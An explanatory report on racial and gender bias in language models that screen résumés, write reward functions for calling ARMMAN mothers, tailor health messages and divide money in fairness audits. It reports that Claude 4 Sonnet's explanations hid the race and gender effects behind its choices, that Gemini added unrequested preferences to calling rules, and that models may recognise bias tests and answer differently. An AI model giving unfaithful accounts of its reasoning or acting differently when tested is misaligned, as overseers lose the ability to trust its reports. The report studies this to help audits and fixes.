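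The prompts seemed to work in the simple version of the test, where the racial gap in interview rates, averaged over the four instructions, was under 2 percentage points in all four open models. The researchers then added a company's name, job locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to nearly 12, in favour of Black candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o also favoured Black candidates, by 7 to 9 points. Every clear gap favoured Black and female candidates, the direction studies of aligned models often find.

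The three commercial models favoured Black candidates by 7 to 11 points even when an instruction ruled out "positive discrimination in favor of historically disadvantaged groups". The gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers removed language about diversity from Meta's page.

Karvonen and Marks report that asking the commercial models for a short explanation before the answer eliminated their bias until a rule was added to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. This pattern is clear in Gemini, whose racial gap rose from almost zero to 7.4 points under the rule. It is less clear in GPT-4o, which already favoured Black candidates by an average of 3.9 points with explanations. The rule raised this only to 4.6, although the model's preference for women doubled from 3.9 to 7.8. For Claude, the researchers also switched to an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when they added the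 rule, because Claude 4 rejected almost everyone under it.

The written reasoning did not reveal any of this. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet chose Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often, and its decision changed with the candidate's identity on 63 résumés. None of its explanations for those decisions mentioned race or gender. For example, it accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker on the same résumé. It mentioned the candidate's military background and dated résumé format in both explanations, but treated them as decisive only when rejecting Baker.

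However, in the hiring test by Arcuschin and colleagues, which used the same résumés, Grok 4.1 Fast often commented on candidates' likely ethnicity, so an employer would have learned more from reading its reasoning.

These prompts still differed from real hiring because they described the employer at length but gave no detailed job requirements. In *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Karvonen explained that most of the résumés would not have suited any one job. He also had no strong explanation for why the top-10% rule increased the bias.

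### Interview rates after the edit

Karvonen and Marks could edit only the four open models. They found the race and gender directions using short, invented decision questions that Tamkin and colleagues had written for Claude 2.0, then applied the edit in the résumé tests, so the method had to work on text quite unlike the text used to build it.

One test replaced candidates' names with membership of a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black colleges, signalled a Black candidate, while Georgetown and Emory signalled a white one. The table gives the racial gaps before and after the edit, averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers favour Black candidates.

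| Model | Names, Meta details | Colleges, Meta details | Names, General Motors details and top-10% rule | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 7.6 → −1.0 | 5.7 → 0.2 | 79.92% → 79.82% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 2.3 → 0.3 | 5.3 → 0.5 | 75.67% → 75.19% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.6 → 1.0 | 2.5 → 0.0 | 77.29% → 76.18% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 7.6 → −2.1 | 5.3 → −0.6 | 73.19% → 69.48% |

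Every racial gap shrank, most to 1 point or less. The largest gap remaining in any test was Mistral's 2.4-point preference for women. The college results are the most impressive, since blinding would not normally remove a college. They also suggest that the models were responding to race and not just to the colleges' prestige, because removing a direction learned from people's race eliminated most of the effect.

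Removing these signals reduced general ability more in some models than in others. On MMLU, the broad exam, Mistral's score barely fell, while Gemma-3 12B's fell by 3.7 points. An employer could reasonably accept Mistral's loss but decide that Gemma's was too large and look for another model.

Some gaps under individual instructions are larger than the averages, because gaps favouring opposite groups can cancel out when averaged. With the instruction to check for hidden assumptions, Gemma-3 12B's preference for women rose from 3.6 points to 5.4 after the edit. Each of these figures is based on 222 matched pairs, so one changed decision moves it by almost half a point. An employer that always uses the same prompt should test that prompt rather than rely on the average over four.

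The gaps also narrowed in very different ways. These are the average interview rates in the first test, with names and Meta details.

| Model | White candidates | Black candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% → 33.2% | 45.5% → 32.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% → 66.9% | 58.6% → 67.1% |

Mistral closed the gap almost entirely by interviewing fewer Black candidates, and it did not interview more white candidates. Gemma-3 12B interviewed more of both groups. Its rate for Black candidates, the group it already favoured, rose by more than 8 points. Correcting bias cannot explain that rise, although Karvonen and Marks say that changes in the overall acceptance rate mainly reflect such correction. The edit seems to have made Gemma more lenient in general. Nobody had labelled which candidates deserved an interview, so the experiment cannot show whether either model's decisions improved.

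### An edit that worked on one prompt and failed on another

Nguyen and Tan (2025) had already edited the representation of race inside two smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, with less success (*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*). The models made university admission and hiring decisions about invented applicants whose names suggested that they were Asian, Black, Latino or white. Gemma admitted 62% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants to university. Llama favoured Asian applicants.

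The researchers' bias score is the standard deviation of the yes/no decisions for the four versions of each applicant, averaged over all applicants. It runs from 0, when all four versions always get the same decision, to 50. Telling Gemma in the prompt not to discriminate raised its score in hiring from 8.6 to 20.3. Several other prompts brought the score to zero, but only because Gemma then rejected every applicant.

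Nguyen and Tan used distributed alignment search to find where Gemma represented race. This method looks for a set of directions along which copying activations from one applicant to another changes the model's decision as swapping their names would. The best set for Gemma had 500 dimensions, about a quarter of the total, and reproduced the effect of a name swap in up to 85% of cases. The researchers then replaced each applicant's values in those dimensions with the average across all races.

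This lowered Gemma's bias score by 57% for admissions (from 13.5 to 5.8) and by 38% for hiring (from 8.6 to 5.3). It also reversed the racial gap in admissions, with Gemma accepting 63% of Black applicants and 58% of white applicants. Deleting the 500 dimensions lowered the admissions score further, to 2.6, but led Gemma to reject every job applicant.

The race dimensions found for admissions also reduced bias in hiring, lowering the bias score from 7.3 to 2.7. But they failed when the researchers presented the same university applications as a bulleted list instead of sentences. Averaging then cut the acceptance rate from about 41% to 4%. Results for Llama were even weaker. Nguyen and Tan conclude that developers will probably have to tailor such edits to each task.

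Karvonen and Marks knew of this result and chose their training text partly to test whether their own edit had the same weakness. Several differences might explain why their edit transferred better. They used larger models and changed one direction per attribute in every layer, whereas Nguyen and Tan changed hundreds of dimensions at the last token of a single layer. An edit to 500 dimensions can more easily overfit to the prompt it was trained on. Neither team ran the other's method on its own tests, so these explanations are guesses. Karvonen acknowledged in his post that he had not compared the edit with fine-tuning, which might have worked just as well.

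### Newer tests and other attributes

Later studies have supported parts of this work without repeating the experiment. Arcuschin and colleagues reproduced the bias but did not try the edit. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (October 2026) develops a more flexible way to erase a concept. But its evaluation measures whether classifiers can still recover the sensitive attribute and perform another task, which does not show who would get an interview.

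In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann examined the activations of Gemma-3 12B, one of the same models, as it assessed mortgage applications. Across 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in the name, the model approved 27.3% of those with white-sounding names and 27.1% of those with Black-sounding names. But the distance between the average activations for the two groups grew from nearly 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last.

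The researchers then pushed the activations for 32 approved white applicants towards the Black average. At the highest strength, 40 times the average difference, almost all the approvals became denials. Pushing approved Black applicants the other way had little effect. In Qwen2.5 14B, another open model, the asymmetry was reversed. The experiment shows that the racial signal can change a decision, but not that it usually does, because a push that strong goes far beyond the effect of a name in normal use.

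The asymmetry matters for affine editing because the midpoint is halfway between two groups' activations, not between their chances of approval. Moving both groups there can make their decisions equal and still make the model approve more or fewer candidates overall. This may partly explain why Gemma-3 12B accepted so many more candidates after the edit.

Researchers have started to study signals other than race and gender, but they have mostly measured these signals rather than removed them. In the models that Fuentes and Mueller studied, stating that a user had a high or low income changed both how strongly the activations pointed in the expertise direction and the reading level of the answers. Stating race or gender mostly did not change the reading level. In medicine, *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that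 gender information was concentrated in the models' middle layers and could be changed reliably at run time.

### Limits of the method

A clinic can edit a model's activations only if it has access to them. Karvonen and Marks measured bias in Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o but could not try to fix it by editing activations, because the companies let customers see only the output. A clinic using one of these models would have to ask the model's developer to make the edit. With an open model, the clinic has to run its own modified copy and test it again after every update.

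The formula also assumes two groups. Karvonen and Marks found one direction between Black and white people and one between men and women. They did not test Asian or Hispanic candidates, non-binary people, or combinations such as Black women. A single line has no one midpoint between three groups, so a developer would need several directions, like those Nguyen and Tan used for four races. The method also leaves signals of age, disability and accent unchanged unless someone builds an edit for each. This is a serious gap for disabled candidates, whom aligned models tend to penalise.

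Moving everyone to the midpoint also assumes that fairness means a person's group should make no difference. An employer that wanted to break ties in favour of an underrepresented group would have to do so in a separate step. In a clinic, an edit at every token might make the model less able to use the patient's sex when it is medically relevant, which none of these studies tested. A more selective edit might avoid the problem. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller used a tool that breaks activations into many separate features and switched off those behind stereotypes about professions. This reduced the stereotypes in Gemma-2 9B, and the model could still recognise the demographics that names suggest.

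None of these studies ranked people after an edit and gave a fixed number of places to those at the top. The top-10% rule was only a sentence in the prompt, and the open models did not follow it, accepting between 37% and 79% of candidates before the edit. Nguyen and Tan likewise wrote in their prompt that a university admitted 1% of applicants, but Gemma admitted 55%.

Equal rates of "yes" do not show who would be selected for a fixed number of places. A researcher could find out by using Karvonen and Marks's test in the kind of simulation described earlier. Over many rounds, the researcher could give each of the 111 résumés one name at random, rank the résumés by the model's probability of "yes", and compare the top 11 with and without the edit.

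## Health messaging: who is contacted and what they are told

When a clinic reaches out to patients, it allocates information as well as scarce contact, such as a phone call, a reminder or a prompt reply. A group that gets vaguer or less useful information can lose out even if everyone gets a call. A language model can affect who is contacted by writing the rule that selects patients, and what they are told by writing the messages.

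### Who gets a call from ARMMAN

ARMMAN, a non-profit organisation in India, sends weekly recorded voice messages about preventive care to pregnant women and new mothers from low-income communities. Some women stop listening. Health workers phone them to encourage them to start again, but there are far more women than the workers can call.

ARMMAN chooses whom to call with a model called a restless multi-armed bandit. The name refers to a gambler deciding which slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", to play. In this model, each woman is a machine and each call is a play. The bandit is "restless" because a woman's listening habits can change whether or not anyone calls her. She counts as engaged in a given week if she listens to more than 30 seconds of a message, which lasts 115 seconds on average. The software uses past records to estimate her chance of being engaged next week with and without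 a call.

A common way to choose is the Whittle index, which estimates how much a call now would add, including its effects in later weeks. The software ranks the women by this index and selects the top k. Looking only one week ahead, the calculation for three women might be:

| Woman | Chance of listening without a call | Chance with a call | Gain from a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
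| Bina | 80% | 85% | 5 points |
| Chitra | 5% | 10% | 5 points |

If only one call is available, Asha gets it. Chitra is the least likely to listen, but she does not rank above Bina, because the ranking depends on how much a call would help rather than how badly someone is doing.

Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* that such models have reduced drops in engagement by about 30% in real use. Those models had one fixed goal, to get as many women as possible to listen. A health worker who wanted to give priority to low-income women in a new district would need a programmer to change that goal.

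### From a request to a calling rule

The Decision-Language Model (DLM) lets the health worker state the new goal in ordinary words. Its language model then writes a reward function, a formula that sets how many points each engaged woman is worth. It does not choose between individual women, unlike the OpenAI model in the study by Gandhi and Balas, which picked between pairs of patients. The system works in five steps.

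1. The health worker types a request, such as "While still prioritizing all, slightly focus on the oldest by age distribution."
2. Gemini Pro, a Google model, reads the request and a list of the facts on record about each woman, including her age group, education, income, language and whose phone she uses. It writes two candidate reward functions, each a single line of code.
3. For each candidate, a planning program learns which women to call in a simulation to earn the most points.
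4. The simulation reports what share of all the engagement came from each age group, income bracket and so on.
5. Gemini reads these reports and picks the candidate that best fits the request. The choice then serves as an example for a second round.

Behari and colleagues built the simulation from anonymised records of 7,668 mothers and tried 16 requests, with 48 women in each run. They scored the results on a scale where 0 matches calling women at random and 1 matches a reward function the researchers wrote by hand for the same request. The DLM averaged 0.92, or 0.85 when it used Gemini's first attempt without steps 3 to 5. The old goal of maximising total listening averaged 0.57.

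The handwritten functions are a strange standard for a request that says "slightly". For the oldest women, the researchers' function was

R = 0.1s + 2s × (oldest)

where s is 1 if the woman is engaged and 0 if not, and "oldest" is 1 if she is in the oldest age group. An engaged woman in that group is worth 2.1 points and anyone else 0.1, which is 21 times less. One of Gemini's functions was s + 0.2s × (oldest), which makes the oldest women worth 1.2 points and everyone else 1. That seems closer to what the health worker asked for.

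This difference can change who gets a call. Suppose Chitra is in the oldest group and Asha is not. If we look one week ahead, a call to Chitra is worth 0.05 × 1.2 = 0.06 points under Gemini's function and a call to Asha is worth 0.30, so Asha still gets the call. Under the researchers' function, a call to Chitra is worth 0.105 points and a call to Asha is worth 0.03, so Chitra gets it.

The vaguer a request is, the more the model can rely on its own associations. One request was to slightly favor women who might have technical trouble reaching a phone, by which the researchers meant women who rely on a husband's or relative's phone. In one run, Gemini wrote and then chose a function that gave 5 extra points to the youngest women, 4 to women in their twenties, 3 to Gujarati speakers and only 2 to women who use a relative's phone. The request didn't mention age or language, and Behari and colleagues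 note that language is an important sign of ethnicity in the region.

The report in step 4 could not have shown the preference for Gujarati speakers, because none of the engagement in that simulation came from them. Anyone who read the line of code would have seen the preference. This is an advantage of having a model write a rule rather than score people, but only if someone at the organisation can and does read the code.

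Unrequested preferences also appeared in a later study, *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to write reward functions for the same programme. When asked to prioritise young and elderly women, a version trained in the usual way also gave points for little schooling and low income. The study's own training method, which discourages confident answers where the training judgements were uncertain, removed the points for income but not for schooling. Some health workers might welcome the unrequested extra help for poorer women.

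### Calls that move from one group to another

The number of calls is fixed, so each extra call to a favoured group means one fewer for everyone else. Behari and colleagues report each group's share of engagement rather than its share of calls, but the shift towards favoured groups is still visible. The table compares two functions, one broad and one steep, that Gemini wrote for the request about the oldest women. The broad function more than doubles the points for women over 30, and the steep one multiplies the points for women over 40 by 21.

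| Group | Share of engagement, broad function | Share of engagement, steep function |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest age group | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| Women in their twenties | 27.8% | 26.2% |
| Women who finished 12th grade | 37.1% | 40.2% |
| Women who finished 6th to 9th grade | 31.7% | 30.3% |
| Hindi speakers | 35.2% | 33.7% |

Gemini chose the steep function. The oldest women's share rose 3.5 points, and every other age group's share fell. The request did not mention education, but women who had finished 12th grade gained almost as much as the oldest women, presumably because many of the oldest women in this small sample had finished school.

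ARMMAN limits what a woman can lose if she isn't selected for a call, because everyone still gets the recorded messages and any woman can request a call through a free number. Behari and colleagues intend their method only for extra calls set aside for underserved groups. But ARMMAN does not record caste or religion, so it could not use its own data to check whether a new rule moved calls away from a caste or a religious minority.

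### Taking the trade-off out of the model's hands

A health worker may want to favour two groups at once, such as low-income women and older women. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) found that the DLM handled such requests unpredictably. It sometimes chose a function that greatly helped one group and did little for the other, and sometimes one that was worse for both groups than another candidate it had already written.

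Their alternative, the Social Choice Language Model, still has Gemini write the candidates, 20 in all, but other software makes the final choice. This software, the adjudicator, gives each candidate a separate score for each part of the request. The score comes from a simulation and measures how much the candidate improves on the ordinary calling policy for that part. A social welfare function, which is a formula for combining the scores, then selects the winner:

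f(s₁, …, sₙ) = [(s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n]^(1/p)

The user chooses p. At p = 1 the formula is the average score, which Verma and colleagues call utilitarian. As p approaches 0, it ranks candidates by the product of their scores (the Nash rule). As p falls towards minus infinity, only the lowest score counts (the egalitarian rule). These rules can disagree, as in this invented example:

| Candidate | Score for low-income women | Score for older women | Sum | Product | Lowest |
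|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | **11** | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 10 | **24** | 4 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 20.25 | **4.5** |

The utilitarian rule selects candidate 1, the Nash rule candidate 2 and the egalitarian rule candidate 3. Even the egalitarian rule does not reward levelling down, because lowering a higher score never raises the lowest one. The health worker's choice of rule is explicit, so colleagues can dispute it.

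The scores are estimates, so the adjudicator can choose wrongly. Verma and colleagues proved that if every estimate lies between α and 1/α times the true score, the chosen candidate's welfare falls short of the best available by at most a fraction 1 − α². With α = 0.9, the loss is at most 19%.

Tests of the system used simulated populations of 2,100 women, with 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. For requests that named two groups, all three welfare rules beat the DLM, both on the groups' combined gain and on the gain of the group that gained less. When Gemini rated the candidates from 1 to 5 in place of the simulation, the results were worse but still better than the DLM's. Adding worked examples to the DLM's prompt helped little.

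The adjudicator can also score each candidate on its side effects. The table shows the change in engagement for the groups a request favoured (summed if there were two) and the unintended shift. The shift is the earth mover's distance between the old and new distributions of engagement across characteristics the request did not name.

| System | What it aimed for | Change for favoured groups | Unintended shift |
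|---|---|---|---|
| DLM | The request | +6.8% | 0.302 |
| DLM | The request, with an instruction to avoid side effects | −0.3% | 0.276 |
| Social Choice Language Model | The request | +13.1% | 0.316 |
| Social Choice Language Model | The request, with side effects scored | +15.4% | 0.099 |

Telling Gemini to avoid side effects barely reduced them and eliminated the benefit to the favoured groups. Scoring side effects outside the model reduced them by about two-thirds. The favoured groups also gained slightly more, which is surprising because a system with an extra goal usually does worse on its original one. This may be because the adjudicator's scores only approximate the measure in the table, so the candidate with the highest score does not always do best on that measure.

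A small shift also doesn't show that the result is fair. Like the no-harm condition, the measure only compares a new policy with the old one, so a policy that keeps neglecting the same women can get a perfect score.

All of these results come from simulations. ARMMAN had made too few live calls to show reliably how much a call helps each woman, so Verma and colleagues generated artificial values for this effect, which largely determine who gets called. Behari and colleagues used only English requests, and write that real use would require field tests and requests in Indian languages.

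### Whether the message changes with the patient

One patient may get a worse message than another even when a clinic contacts both. In *Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation by Large Language Models*, Hanna, Wakene and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences in discharge instructions, which tell patients how to care for themselves after leaving hospital. They made four versions of the records of each of 100 hospital encounters with HIV patients, labelled African American, Asian, Hispanic white and non-Hispanic white. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3 70B each wrote instructions for all 400 versions.

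The researchers compared the texts on emotional tone, subjectivity, reading difficulty, most frequent words, and how many people, places and organisations they named. Only one comparison, the count of names in GPT-4's texts, was significant (p = 0.047), and no pair of groups differed significantly after correction for multiple tests. With 28 comparisons, one or two would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance.

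This is reassuring about tone and reading level, but it is weak evidence about medical content. Two sets of instructions can be equally easy to read even if only one explains what to do after a missed dose. The statistical tests could also have missed small differences because they treated the four groups as unrelated patients. Each patient appeared in all four groups, so matching the versions would have made the tests more sensitive. The models are also old by late-2026 standards.

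Hanna and colleagues put race in the record but did not ask the models to use it. Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, asked models to write for particular audiences, though about climate and energy policy rather than health. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large wrote 1,320 short messages for men or women in four age groups. Each message also had a theme and an American region.

Islam's Persuasion Bias Index adds three features of a message:

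PBI = (H − L)/(H + L) + (C − D)/(C + D) + 0.1 × I

H counts verbs that suggest high agency, L counts verbs that suggest low agency, C counts words of certainty such as "will" and "must", D counts hedges such as "might", and I counts commands. GPT-4o's messages averaged 0.56 for men and 0.33 for women, and Llama's averaged 0.12 for men and −0.01 for women. The gap between men and women in Mistral's messages was too small to distinguish from chance.

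The most consistent difference was in certainty, with all three models hedging more when they wrote to women. Mistral, however, gave women slightly more commands. The agency count is less reliable because it seems to have included nouns, such as "waves" in a message about "sun, wind, and waves". Islam also concludes that adding a theme and region strengthened the bias, but the study had too few messages without them to measure persuasion in both conditions.

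If a health message tells men that a treatment "will" help but tells women that it "might", the difference could affect who seeks care. Islam's study measured only the wording, not its effect on readers. A hedged message may be more persuasive to some people, and it may be more accurate.

### When tailoring is fair

Patients can benefit from different health messages. A patient who reads only Spanish needs a message in Spanish, and a Black patient might want to know that a vaccine's trial included Black volunteers. But tailoring by group treats each reader as typical of the group, and it can leave some people without facts that others receive. Whether tailoring is worth these risks depends on how well group membership predicts what will help someone.

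A health service could use a model to predict each person's reaction to a message and choose which one to send. Qadri, Nhu and colleagues (2025), in *PHORECAST*, collected data for this purpose from 1,095 American adults. Each participant looked at five health campaigns, drawn from a set of 37 posters, and rated their emotions, concern and motivation from 1 to 9. The researchers trained two models that can read images, Llama 3.2 11B and Gemma 3 12B, to predict these ratings from people's demographics and personality.

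A prediction counted as accurate if it was within two points of the real rating. That is a loose standard, since random guessing met it 65.6% of the time in one test. In that test, training raised Llama's accuracy from 60.7% to 82.2%.

Training did not improve accuracy for every group. In a separate breakdown by group, it raised Llama's accuracy from 52% to 70% for women and from 67% to 70% for men, which almost closed the gap between them. But Gemma's accuracy fell from 68% to 65% for people aged 25 to 34, the largest age group. It also fell from 89% to 58% for non-binary people, though that result is based on only 36 ratings, probably from two or three participants. If a service used these predictions to choose messages, groups with less accurate predictions would tend to get less suitable messages.

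Race and gender added almost nothing to the trained Llama's predictions of what people say about a poster. Given only demographic facts, the model was right 74.9% of the time. Hiding either race or gender changed that by less than 0.2 percentage points, while hiding education lowered it by 1.3. Given only personality profiles, the model was right 77.7% of the time. The predictions don't cover what people do after seeing the poster, but they suggest that a service has little to gain from choosing a message by race or gender.

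A randomised trial supports the same conclusion. In *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?*, Reddinger, Levine and Charness (2022) recruited unvaccinated Americans in April 2021. The main analysis covered 2,621 people who were Black, Latino, politically conservative, religious or parents, many of whom belonged to more than one group. Each person read ten messages about a hypothetical vaccine, some general and some, chosen at random, tailored to their groups. For example, a Latino participant might see a photo of a quinceañera, a girl's fifteenth birthday party, with a message about seeing family again.

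Each additional tailored element raised the share of people "highly likely" to get vaccinated by about a third of a percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero. No single group clearly benefited. The trial cannot rule out a modest gain from several elements together. It measured stated intentions, and people, not a language model, wrote the messages. Tailoring can also backfire if it uses the wrong messenger. In an unplanned analysis, an endorsement from Anthony Fauci, then the US government's best-known infectious disease expert, lowered conservatives' intention to get vaccinated.

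Tailoring messages is easier to defend when it follows preferences the person has stated, such as language or call time, and when everyone gets the same medical facts. The trial gives clinics little reason to expect that varying their arguments by race, gender or religion would bring enough benefit to justify the risk of stereotyping.

### Equal contact and unequal take-up

A call or reminder helps only if the person acts on it. *Mind the Gap* (Zhou, 2023) studies this with reminders about food assistance in the United States. Recipients of Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) benefits have to renew them periodically, which the agency cannot do for them, and many eligible people lose their benefits because of the paperwork.

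Let R = 1 if a person gets a reminder, T = 1 if they renew, and Y be how well off they are afterwards. If a reminder helps only by leading people to renew, its expected value for someone with characteristics x is

[P(T = 1 | R = 1, x) − P(T = 1 | R = 0, x)] × [E(Y | T = 1, x) − E(Y | T = 0, x)]

The first bracket is how much a reminder raises the chance of renewal, and the second is how much renewal improves the person's situation. Two groups that get the same number of reminders and need the benefits equally can still gain very different amounts, because reminders may raise the chance of renewal more in one group than in the other.

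Suppose an agency can send 200 reminders, and groups A and B each have at least 200 people. A reminder raises the chance of renewal by 20 percentage points in group A and by 5 percentage points in group B.

| Plan | Extra renewals in A | Extra renewals in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 reminders to A | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 100 to each group | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| 40 to A and 160 to B | 8 | 8 | 16 |

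An agency that wanted only to maximize renewals would send nothing to group B. Equal contact gives group A four times as much benefit as group B, while equal benefit produces nine fewer renewals than equal contact. Zhou reports a similar problem in the SNAP data, where choosing whom to remind without regard to fairness could create substantial gaps in access. The link between how much people would benefit from renewal and whether they responded to a reminder was weaker among nonwhite recipients.

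Zhou therefore recommends finding out which bracket causes a gap before trying to fix it. If people in group B ignore reminders because the form is in English, a translated form would help more than extra reminders. If the translation raised their response to 20 points, 100 reminders to each group would produce 20 renewals in each, and the agency would not have to help one group at the other's expense.

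Restless bandits can have the same problem because they prioritise women whose listening improves after a call. A woman who has to borrow her husband's phone may respond less, so the software may rank her low for the same reason she needs help. Engagement is also only a step towards better health, since someone who listens to 30 seconds of advice about a clinic visit still has to get to the clinic.

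### Which links researchers have tested with a debiased model

The only fairness interventions in these studies are two by Verma and colleagues, an instruction to Gemini and a choice made outside the model. None of the studies removed bias from a language model's weights or internal activations and then measured who was contacted, what they were told or whether they benefited.

| Link | Evidence | Result with a fairness intervention |
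|---|---|---|
| From a request to a calling rule and engagement | Simulations by Behari and colleagues, Verma and colleagues and Kim and colleagues | The instruction failed and the outside choice worked, both in simulation |
| From a person's group to the wording of a message | Text comparisons by Hanna and colleagues and Islam | Not tested |
| From a message to the reader's reaction | Ratings collected by Qadri and colleagues and a trial by Reddinger and colleagues | Not tested |
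| From contact to take-up | Analysis of reminders by Zhou, without a language model | Not tested |
| From take-up to better health | Not measured in these studies | Not tested |

The effect of debiasing on the first of these links is hard to predict. A debiased model might not have given Gujarati speakers extra points for supposed trouble with phones. But a health worker who asks for priority for "at-risk" women relies on the model's information about which women face which obstacles. Training a model to treat poverty or poor access as equally likely in every group could remove some of that information, and the model's rule might then miss the women the health worker had in mind.

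## How the form of a test changes the bias it finds

Published audits give contradictory results about which groups language models favour. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight earlier audits of how models rate or choose people. Two found that models favoured women and ethnic minorities, four found the opposite, and two found that the direction varied.

Some of the disagreement comes from testing different models. Two of the four audits that found bias against women and minorities tested only GPT-3.5. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 had this bias, while most later models had the opposite one. A model can also change while its name stays the same. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested a model twice under the same identifier, a year apart, and found significantly different patterns of bias.

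One audit on Lukk's list found opposite biases in the same two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B. The models favored women when picking from several job candidates, but set lower salaries for women than for equally qualified men when given one candidate at a time. The two tests differed in both the task and the number of candidates shown to the models at once.

Auditors also choose how obvious to make the test. In a transparent test, the model receives applications that are identical except for the name. In a disguised test, the applicants also have different backgrounds, as they would in ordinary work.

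### Six hundred requests for money

Lukk built FairFund-Bench to compare these choices within one set of materials. Lukk wrote 75 short appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education by hand, using 1.3 million campaigns on the fundraising site GoFundMe as a guide to length and content. Each appeal has eight versions, with names that signal one of four racial groups and one of two genders, for a total of 600 requests.

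Fourteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked bundles of two to five requests, and divided $10,000 among the requests in a bundle.

In the ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. In the rankings, Asian claimants placed 0.067 places below white claimants. Hispanic claimants placed 0.044 places below, a difference that could be due to chance, and Black claimants showed no clear difference. These effects are tiny. A gap of 0.09 points equals one extra point for about one in 11 claimants, and a gap of 0.067 places equals one lost place in about 15 rankings.

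The reversal was also clear only for Asian claimants, who gained on one task and lost on the other. The benchmark doesn't show what caused it. Models rated requests one at a time but ranked several together, so the cause could be either the task or the comparison with other people. A researcher could separate these by having models rate several requests shown together.

Dividing money shows the effect of disguising the test more clearly, because the task stays the same. The dollar figures are average gaps between groups, regardless of which group received more.

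| | Transparent test | Disguised test |
|---|---|---|
| Bundles split equally when race varied (median model) | 100% | 2% |
| Bundles split equally when gender varied (median model) | 100% | 28% |
| Average race gap | $36 | $121 |
| Average gender gap | $25 | $102 |

An equal share for four claimants is $2,500, so the larger race gap is about 5% of that. An auditor who used only the transparent test would have concluded that nearly all the models treated the groups identically. The main exception was Grok 4.20, which split the money equally in only about a third of the bundles that varied race.

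### How a disguised test isolates race

If a Black claimant needs rent after a car accident and a white claimant has medical bills, a difference in their awards could come from the story. Lukk's solution is to balance the stories across many bundles instead of within each one. All the requests in a bundle come from the same category, such as rent, and share the same type of cause. The names and stories rotate through four bundles like this:

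| | First request | Second request | Third request | Fourth request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle 1 | White, story 1 | Black, story 2 | Hispanic, story 3 | Asian, story 4 |
| Bundle 2 | Black, story 3 | White, story 4 | Asian, story 1 | Hispanic, story 2 |
| Bundle 3 | Hispanic, story 4 | Asian, story 3 | White, story 2 | Black, story 1 |
| Bundle 4 | Asian, story 2 | Hispanic, story 1 | Black, story 4 | White, story 3 |

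Statisticians call this a Graeco-Latin square. Each group appears once with every story and once in every position. Suppose story 1 earns an extra $400. It adds $400 to one of the four white awards and one of the four Black awards, so both averages rise by $100 and the difference between them stays the same. The advantage of being listed first cancels in the same way. Any difference that remains comes from the names or chance.

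Chance is a bigger problem for the disguised test than for the transparent one. The $121 figure averages the absolute size of each model's gap, so random variation pushes it up. That variation is large when a model responds to different stories and absent when it always splits the money equally. Some of the increase from $36 to $121 may therefore be noise. A placebo comparison between two sets of names from the same group would show how much.

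### What an equal split means

Lukk suggests three explanations for the equal splits. The models may detect that someone is testing them for bias. They may have learned to respond this way to pairs that resemble the bias tests in their training data. Or the equal splits may simply be correct, since people who differ only in name have equal claims.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, to rank bundles of four applications, with ties allowed. The models tied every bundle in which the applications differed only in a name that signalled race, and every bundle in which they differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Models can therefore produce ties without being especially cautious about race.

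This doesn't rule out that the models recognized the test, because they described the hobby bundles as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, as often as they did the race bundles. When the applications had different contents, the models gave that description unprompted only 2% of the time.

Under any of these explanations, an equal split is weak evidence of how the model will behave in deployment. Two real patients almost never have the same note, so the model has to weigh different facts, and a small preference can affect how it does so. The clinic also can't divide a phone call between two patients, so something has to break the tie.

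Vohra and Ravikiran mainly tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage, and they did not find it in any of them. Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than white applicants', about half of Lukk's figure and not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The hiring rankings were precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as the 0.067 places Lukk reported, but the lending and triage rankings were not.

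One possible reason is that Lukk required a strict order, while Vohra and Ravikiran permitted ties. Forcing a model to order people it would otherwise rate equally may produce some of the bias that the test measures. When Vohra and Ravikiran ran Lukk's requests on their models, the rating and ranking effects were in the same directions as before, but both could be due to chance.

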